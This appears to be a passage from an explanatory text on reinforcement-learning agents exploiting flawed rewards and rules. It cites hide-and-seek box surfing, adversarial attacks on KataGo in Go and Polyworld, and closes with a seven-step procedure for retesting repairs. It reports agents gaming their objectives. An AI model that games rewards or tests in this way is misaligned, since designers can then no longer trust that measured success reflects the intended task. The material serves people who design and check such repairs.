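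Randomization makes an exploit unreliable. Suppose an invisible fence surrounds the map in half of the rounds, and a hider that tries to run off the map gets −6 if it hits the fence and +5 if there is no fence. Running off then averages −0.5, so the hider stops doing it. If the hider could see the fence, it would still run off in the rounds without one. Randomization can also help agents discover new strategies, as random walls did in hide-and-seek.

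Changing the objective makes sense when the measured reward ranks the most likely strategies incorrectly and closing the exploits one by one would take too long. The term that keeps an agent close to a base policy limits how far it can exploit a flaw, but can also keep it from finding a much better legitimate strategy. A designer who wants inventive behaviour may find that restriction unacceptable.

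### When repairs hold

A repair doesn't always lead to another exploit. The small game has only three strategies, so two penalties leave the fort as the only choice. A larger environment may also have few enough exploits to close one by one, provided the repairs don't add new ones.

The hide-and-seek researchers wrote that their game's space of strategies was bounded and "likely will not surpass the six modes" they had observed. They were judging from experience with the game, not from a proof, and they had earlier expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Their prediction also applied only to the game as it stood, so it wouldn't cover what happened after a repair that removed box surfing.

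Some repairs have lasted. The rule against early passing completely stopped the passing attack, and later attacks used different weaknesses. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, contrasts the passing attack with the cyclic one, which was much harder to defend against. In Polyworld, making parents supply their offspring's energy permanently ended the motionless colonies. Both repairs removed the condition that made the exploit work, whereas the practice positions in Go taught KataGo to respond to examples of the cyclic attack, and variations of it still worked.

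An incomplete repair can also be good enough if the remaining exploits take far more training to find than the agents will ever receive, because those exploits may never appear. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could find enough varied attacks for it to train against. But the attackers still needed only a fraction of the computing power used to train their victims, so none of the defences had yet made attacks impractical to find.

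### Retesting after a repair

These results suggest a procedure for checking a repair, which the designer should repeat each time the rewards or rules change.

1. **Save the agents before the repair.** Keep copies of all the policies, including some from before the exploit appeared, and record how often agents use the exploit and how well they do the task.

2. **Replay the old exploit without further training.** If it still works, the repair has failed. If it doesn't, the designer has learned only that the repair stops this particular version, as with the original cyclic attacker's 50 defeats.

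3. **Train the exploiting agents again.** Continue from the saved copies to look for variations of the old exploit, and also start from earlier copies or from scratch to look for different ones. In Go, the first approach found new cyclic attacks and the second found the gift attack.

4. **Let the opponents adapt too.** In the small game, forts appear right after the first penalty and mostly disappear once the seeker responds. Training should continue until both sides' strategies have stopped changing for some time.

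5. **Try any new exploit in the unrepaired environment.** If it works there against the same opponents, the weakness was probably there before. If it works only after the repair, examine the new rule or reward, and move any boundary it uses to see whether the agents follow.

6. **Check the intended behaviour.** Compare task performance before and after the repair, using the same opponents. A penalty that stops an exploit by making agents give up the task needs replacing, as does a rule that blocks legitimate strategies.

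7. **Match the search to the training run.** An exploit like box surfing can take hundreds of millions of rounds to appear, so a short retest may miss it. Record how much training each search used along with its result, and search again before giving the agents a longer run, a larger network or new abilities.
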